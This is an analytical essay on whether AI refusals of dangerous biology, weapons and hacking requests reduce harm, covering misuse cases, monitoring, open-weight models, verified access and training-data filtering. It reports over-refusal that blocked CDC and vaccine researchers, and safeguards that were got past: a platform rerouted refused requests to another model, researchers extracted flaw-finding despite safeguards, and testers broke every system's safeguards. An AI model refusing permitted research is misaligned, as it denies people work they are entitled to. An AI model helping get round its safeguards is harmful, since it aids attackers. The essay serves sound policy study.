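The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests. For another 15 per cent, they warned about the danger and then supplied the content. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Companies seem to have concentrated on weapons recipes, which people can often find elsewhere, and paid less attention to the planning around them.

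The models complied with 17 per cent of technical requests when the stated purpose was openly harmful, and 42 per cent when the same requests came with a legitimate purpose. They are therefore better at stopping people who state a harmful intent than people who don't. But they still did not comply with more than half of the requests that came with a legitimate purpose, so this kind of refusal policy can turn away real researchers and still help some attackers.

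Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in the result, since it wants developers to adopt tests built by specialists like its own staff. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and each test was a single question with no follow-up. A Cisco researcher says in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) that no model is completely safe from a persistent enough user.

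### What Anthropic found after blocking biologists

Providers can see what happens after a refusal, which a benchmark doesn't show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could affect how it spreads and evades immunity. They appeared to be civilian scientists but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic's staff to investigate, and they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

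The refusal displaced some of the work to another model. The platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much worse the competitor's model was.

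In the second case the refusals had more effect. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher fell back on two of the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that these mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study planning, and that they helped much less than a stronger model would have.

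The classifier stopped little or nothing in the other three cases. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The project would weaken a virus, a common step towards a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The last two cases involved toxins that can be medicines or poisons. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

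A search engine would not have given any of these users a finished grant application. They were trained scientists who could presumably find and read the relevant papers, so Claude was mostly saving them time. When an AI refuses a request, it withholds the work it would have done as well as information.

It is still uncertain whether any of this was dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The secrecy prevents outside experts from checking Anthropic's judgement. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

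Even so, the first case shows that a model's users are easier to notice than a web page's readers, because they reveal what they are doing to get more useful help than a search engine can give. The owner of a page about viruses learns little more than that somebody opened it. The chikungunya applicants had to tell Claude what they wanted to do and where so that it could write their application. In one of the toxin cases, a researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in progress reports, which revealed to Anthropic that there was something to hide.

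Detection can reduce harm even if the refused answer is available elsewhere. Let v be the chance that the provider notices a dangerous user and somebody intervenes in time. If this is independent of everything else, the user's chance of causing harm falls from p to

(1 − v) × [(1 − b) × p + b × q]

When the next-best source is just as good, q equals p and the expression becomes (1 − v) × p. If a user has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm (p) and a 10 per cent chance of being caught in time (v), the overall chance of harm is 1.8 per cent, though the refusal itself did nothing to reduce it. But a refusal can also lower v, because it prompts the user to look elsewhere, perhaps to a model that nobody monitors.

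### Chatbots in real plots

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The attacks did not necessarily depend on AI, and its contribution seems to have varied a great deal, judging by the records of individual cases.

On 1 January 2025 an American special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal acts, though the warnings evidently did not deter him. If the information was public, a refusal would probably have delayed him by a few minutes while he used a search engine, and he already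 had more relevant training than most people.

Monitoring came closer to making a difference in Canada. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. Employees considered telling the police, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account. The ban did not prevent the attack, and nobody can say whether a call to the police would have.

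The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. Mediafax's *WSJ* describes one who got detailed instructions for making a poison and mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI banned such accounts without alerting the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, American law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests, but OpenAI says it reports them when it identifies an imminent and credible risk.

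In these cases the refusal failed and the monitoring worked, but v stayed low because nobody outside the company heard about the user. If companies reported every alarming question, the police could not investigate them all, because novelists, students and worried parents ask about poisons too. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, was calmer about the findings and judged that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models.

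The clearest example of help that a search could not have given comes from Yemen, where Anthropic found a group using several copies of Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The New York Times wrote that the context pointed to the Houthi militia. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

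A search engine can return papers about guidance systems, but it can't write the software or work out what went wrong in a particular test. Each blocked request therefore hindered the group, though Anthropic can't say how much, and the group may have completed some of that work in other ways. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had already used Claude to build simulation tools that worked without it, so the ban ended Claude's engineering help but left the group with those tools.

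Records of plots can't show how often refusals succeed. If someone with a casual interest asks a chatbot for help, gets a refusal and gives up, there is no attack for the police to investigate or for a tracker to count. The recorded cases are mostly ones in which refusals failed or the attacker did not need the answer. They do show that refusals are not enough to stop a committed attacker.

### The cost to legitimate scientists

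Refusals also stop people who are trying to prevent disease. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was apparently the cruise ship outbreak in spring 2026, which killed at least three people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'The CDC is not even a player.'* (2026). Hantavirus does not spread easily, so a delay probably mattered less than it would have in a faster epidemic. But scientists' questions about a dangerous pathogen are most urgent during a new outbreak.

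A scientist whose laboratory wanted to help design a Lassa fever vaccine wrote *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The disease had resurged in Nigeria, and the government there had called for research. The scientist accepts that safeguards are important but asks whether models could recognise a good intention. They could do so only to a limited extent, because an attacker can claim the same intention.

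Companies differ in how readily their models refuse. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Alexandra Sanderford, one of its safety leaders, said the company accepted "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

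Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, measured how often AI models answer biology prompts they should refuse and refuse prompts they should answer. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that it should answer. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Individual models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts.

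Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless prompts, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in sensitive subjects, such as virology and laboratory safety, so a virologist would meet them often, though a student of plant biology might never notice them.

Because malicious users are rare, even a modest error rate can affect far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives 100,000 legitimate questions like those in the test, along with ten malicious ones. At the measured rates, it would wrongly refuse about 23,700 legitimate questions and correctly refuse nine or ten malicious ones, or roughly 2,500 wrongful refusals for every correct one. That could be worth it if one of the ten might otherwise cause an epidemic, but it would be a very bad tradeoff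 if the malicious users could get equally good answers from a search.

Researchers and attackers can also turn to another company's model. In July 2026, Marshall and colleagues combined the results for leading closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that together they answered about 60 per cent of the dangerous prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of these answers. A virologist or an attacker whom Claude refuses may therefore lose little more than time.

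The tests recorded only whether a model gave the requested content, not whether the answer was correct or better than a web page. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model withholds anything valuable. The rates also change quickly, so a company's measurement of its model's refusals may not hold a few months later. Between May and July, the refusal rate on the dangerous prompts fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20.

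### Letting verified researchers through

Many people who work on these safeguards want companies to check who a user is instead of guessing from the question. Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access. Models would refuse almost everyone's questions about a very small set of the most dangerous topics, and developers would remove that material from training data. Scientists whose institutions vouch for them could ask about a wider set of sensitive methods. Everything else would be open to all.

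OpenAI already has controlled access programmes for approved researchers. After its biology cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. Such a programme could have helped the CDC researchers, whose identity and employer are easy to confirm. It would also let a company tighten refusals for anonymous users with less damage to science.

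But checking identity doesn't reveal intent. The people in Anthropic's five cases were real scientists, some at credible institutions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any check. Even an honest researcher may not know what the work is for. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

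Marshall and colleagues also note that approved users may share their passwords, impostors may fake credentials, and standards of oversight differ between countries and institutions. A large American university can vouch for its staff more easily than a small laboratory in Nigeria, though the laboratory may be closer to the next outbreak. If companies approve only institutions they already know, they will exclude many of the people whom over-refusal hurts now.

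Verification would also have to continue after approval. Anthropic wants to combine it with data retention, so that staff can investigate approved users who start acting suspiciously. Drug companies and universities may not want an AI company to keep records of their unpublished research. Without those records, the provider would be much less able to detect misuse by trained users with laboratories.

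## Do refusals still protect when similar models can be downloaded?

A provider can record users' conversations only while it runs the model. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer can't see their conversations.

An open-weight model resembles a document on a foreign server. Once copies have spread, the developer can't recall them and no court can reach everyone who has one. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, so its refusals last only as long as users leave them in place. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), an essay on biological risk published in The Counterfactual, notes the irony that the best of these models come from China, whose government runs the most sophisticated internet censorship in the world.

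US export controls may have encouraged Chinese laboratories to publish their models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the controls have left these laboratories short of advanced chips since 2022. A company that can't serve every customer itself has more reason to publish its model and let others run it.

### The hardware a large model needs

Unlike a document, a large model takes expensive equipment to use. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world. At one byte each, the parameters would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, while a good home computer has perhaps 64. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese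 article on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes running Kimi K3 locally as impractical.

Most people will therefore use the largest open models through a hosting company. That company can do most of what the provider of a closed model does, including running classifiers, keeping records and banning accounts. A government could require these measures, so regulators could start with hosting companies, much as they can start with registrars and payment firms when dealing with a website.

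But a customer who rents bare machines and loads the model himself reveals much less than one who sends questions to a hosted model. Some hosts will also be in countries that impose no such rules. Smaller open models need far less equipment. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that the cost of developing a model with any given level of ability has historically fallen quickly. The need for hardware therefore becomes less of an obstacle over time.

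### A lag of four to seven months

A person whom a closed model refuses loses more by switching to an open model the further the best open models are behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave its first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

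AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest normally required a specialist with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

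AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model can stall either from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping a long plan going.

These results cover only cyber ability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. An open model might be two months behind in chemistry and a year behind in virology, and these tests would not show it.

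The open models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could afford many more attempts with V4-Pro, though its attempts got less far on average.

### Kimi K3 and the jump in April

AISI's comparison matched open models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Kimi K3 was an early test of how quickly open models would catch up.

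AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before Moonshot published the files. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on attacks against browser software | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
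| Flaws it turned into a full takeover, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. A single estimate of the lag in months may not show differences like the one in the second row, where Kimi K3 scored zero on the most serious outcome. Yet it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two most reliable closed models. That difference may matter little to an attacker who can tolerate nine failures. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and defenders of a real network might notice the failures.

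The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). It found that the best closed models had a smaller lead in basic knowledge than in keeping a long operation going through setbacks.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2's capabilities only a few months behind those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both areas.

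The biology result suggests that open models have already reached a level of ability that worried a closed developer. The Counterfactual recounts that Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after people with the model did 2.53 times as well as people without it in an internal trial on acquiring biological weapons. If GLM-5.2 really is only months behind Opus 4.7 in biology, it can probably help at least as much as Opus 4 could. A novice might still be unable to carry out the work, for the reasons the laboratory trial showed.

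### Why estimates of the lag differ

Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two to seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI combined many cyber tests into one index and estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each new open model's release date with the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score for general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

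Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. In its trends report, which covered models up to October 2025, AISI cited a gap of four months on a general index and up to eight months on the length of task a model can complete. AISI suggested that developers behind the leaders may tune their models to popular tests, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. In either case, a measured lag of 64 days would understate the lag in practice.

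Raschka points out that companies with closed models may also develop an ability months before they release it. In that case, defenders with early access get a longer head start than the public release dates suggest.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it between May and August. If the closed model reliably refuses to use that ability for attackers, its refusals give the rest of the world some protection for four to seven months, because the attackers' next-best source is worse during that time. Once the open model is released, anyone able to use it can get the same help from it, and the closed model's refusals no longer protect against that person.

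How much this delay prevents depends on how long defenders need to make the ability less dangerous, for example by repairing software. If they start in January, the number of months of exposure that refusals remove is

the smaller of the lag and the repair time

The table shows how long attackers could use the ability before defenders finish, on the assumption that the refusals never fail.

| Repair time | No refusals | Open model after 4 months | Open model after 7 months |
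|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months exposed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 months exposed | 2 | 0 |
| 24 months | 24 months exposed | 20 | 17 |

A company that repairs its systems in three months is safe with either lag. A company that needs six months is safe only with the longer lag, so the narrowing AISI measured could matter a great deal to it. An organisation that needs two years is exposed for most of that time regardless of what closed models refuse, though the refusals still spare it several months of attacks.

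All of this assumes defenders begin repairs in January. If they wait until the open model appears, they are still exposed for the whole time repairs take, and the refusals only delay the attacks until later in the year.

AISI calls the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of a similar downloadable one an "adaptation buffer". It accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give people time to adopt beneficial uses and strengthen their defences. Each new closed model starts another buffer, so refusals can keep the abilities available to most attackers a few months behind those available to defenders.

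Defenders can use the time best if they have the closed model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive work. But a small hospital or local council is unlikely to be in such a group. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch, according to The Next Web, that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

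Defenders may have to prepare for AI models that can break into well-protected company networks. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network with greatly strengthened protections in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models ran without their safeguards. The network had no human defenders and some of its protections were switched off, and an error made the start easier than AISI intended.

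If open models continue to lag by 4 to 7 months, one could do the same by about April to July 2027. It could happen sooner, because both OpenAI models came out before the announcement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Many could install updates and tighten access by next summer, but few could replace old equipment.

The timing argument is weaker in biology. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years. A delay of a few months would help with smaller jobs, such as getting more DNA suppliers to screen their orders. If the open model arrives before the larger defences are ready, the refusals will have prevented only the attacks that would have come in those few months.

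Refusals also protect only if they are hard to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed ten minutes with one leading model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. An expert attacker may therefore not have to wait until a similar model can be downloaded, though a novice probably would.

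### Do refusals burden only honest users?

One objection is that attackers will switch to an open model, while refusals will still obstruct people who follow the rules. For example, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, came under a cyberattack, it asked leading closed models for help. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM for its defence, according to @IT.

This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders when they most need help, and it is also evidence that open models protect people. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Delangue has an interest in the question because his company depends on open models, but the refusals he complains about did happen.

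Many attackers use whatever model is most convenient, which weakens the objection that they could download a similar one. The Las Vegas bomber used ChatGPT, and the rocket group in Yemen kept using Claude despite its refusals. The group's members evidently had the skill to run another model, so they may have stayed because Claude was better or because switching was a nuisance. Roberts's work on China suggests that small inconveniences deter a large share of ordinary users, and running an open model involves several, such as choosing one and finding a machine that can run it.

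But the model people have closest to hand may not be a closed one for much longer. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of company use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers choose among models more deliberately than most people do, so the figure overstates how far the public has moved to Chinese models. Still, a person who already uses an open model at work doesn't have to look for one after a refusal.

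A refusal could also make things slightly worse if it sends a dangerous user to an equally good open model, away from the people who might notice him. But the provider has at least seen the question it refused and can act if it is alarming enough.

An open model as good as a closed one removes most of the protection that the closed model's refusals give against determined attackers, and some of the protection against casual ones. The refusals still hinder honest users as much as before. A company could relax its refusals on a subject once open models match its own, and keep them strict for the newest abilities. This would have helped Hugging Face if GLM was already good enough for the job, as it seems to have been.

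### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned. Another approach is to keep the model from learning that information, so that a user who removes the safeguards has less to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training data. Their two-stage filter first searched every document for terms common in papers on hazardous biology, and passed about nine in ten documents without further checks. A small classifier then separated hazardous material from ordinary biology in the rest. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

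The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the first stage had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main collection. To measure hazardous knowledge without using real weapons information, the team tested the models on the WMDP benchmark, whose questions cover related but less dangerous facts.

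On the harder version of the test, which didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The team also trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material, but the models still knew much less of it than the unfiltered one. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after their initial training. Those added safeguards also wore off when the team trained the models further on harmless text, which many companies do to adapt a model to their own work.

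O'Brien and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could pay for more training than they tried, but they think he would have more trouble finding good material to train on. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous texts would require rarer expertise. The cost and expertise needed would be a serious obstacle for one person, but not for a government.

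A bigger limitation is that filtering removes only what the model has memorised. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A model that can search the web could find such a passage itself. Adding another safeguard made the models much worse at using supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that depends on search offers little uplift, because a person could run the same search. The objection that copies exist elsewhere therefore supports filtering in this case. The argument is weaker when the person is a novice, because a filtered model could explain a page they can't follow. However, AI models gave no advantage on the one virology task for which Zhang and colleagues supplied the relevant paper.

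The filtered models were also small, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

Moonshot has since tried something similar on a very large model, removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it did not want to publish a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. The failure rate doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor.

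Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted its model to have. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still sell a useful model, but few customers would want one that can't write or repair code.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Governments can also try to control who uses a closed model, and in June 2026 the United States tried to do so by nationality. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS News Hour that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House.

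On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable them for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

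On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to new models for testing. It also added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

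The order probably withheld very little from attackers. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but a Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that many security experts who had seen the Amazon report agreed. For this ability, q was about equal to p. Meanwhile, defenders lost access to the best models available, as dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter.

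The episode is a weaker test of whether borders could protect more dangerous abilities, because nobody had shown that the technique gave access to the full hacking skill of Mythos 5, which no open model could match at the time. If the technique had given that access, a shutdown might have been worth the disruption.

A rule based on nationality was also unusually hard to apply. A geoblock needs only a user's apparent location, but to sort users by citizenship, Anthropic would have had to check everyone's identity documents, including those of people in the United States. Even with those checks, an attacker could borrow an American's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks.

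Even perfectly enforced access restrictions would have kept Fable 5's general abilities from foreigners for only a few months. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone in the world could download, had overtaken Fable 5 by 4 November, less than five months after Fable 5's release. Fable 5 may have stayed ahead in hacking for longer, because Moonshot had deliberately limited Kimi's hacking ability.

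In late July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, White House officials accused Chinese companies of improperly copying American models and hinted that they might ban American firms from using Chinese ones. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. A ban would bind American businesses and hosting companies, but attackers would keep any copies they had already downloaded.

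China could do more because it can act before a developer releases a model. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. If the final rules treat publishing a model's files as an export, they could keep the most capable Chinese hacking models from becoming public.
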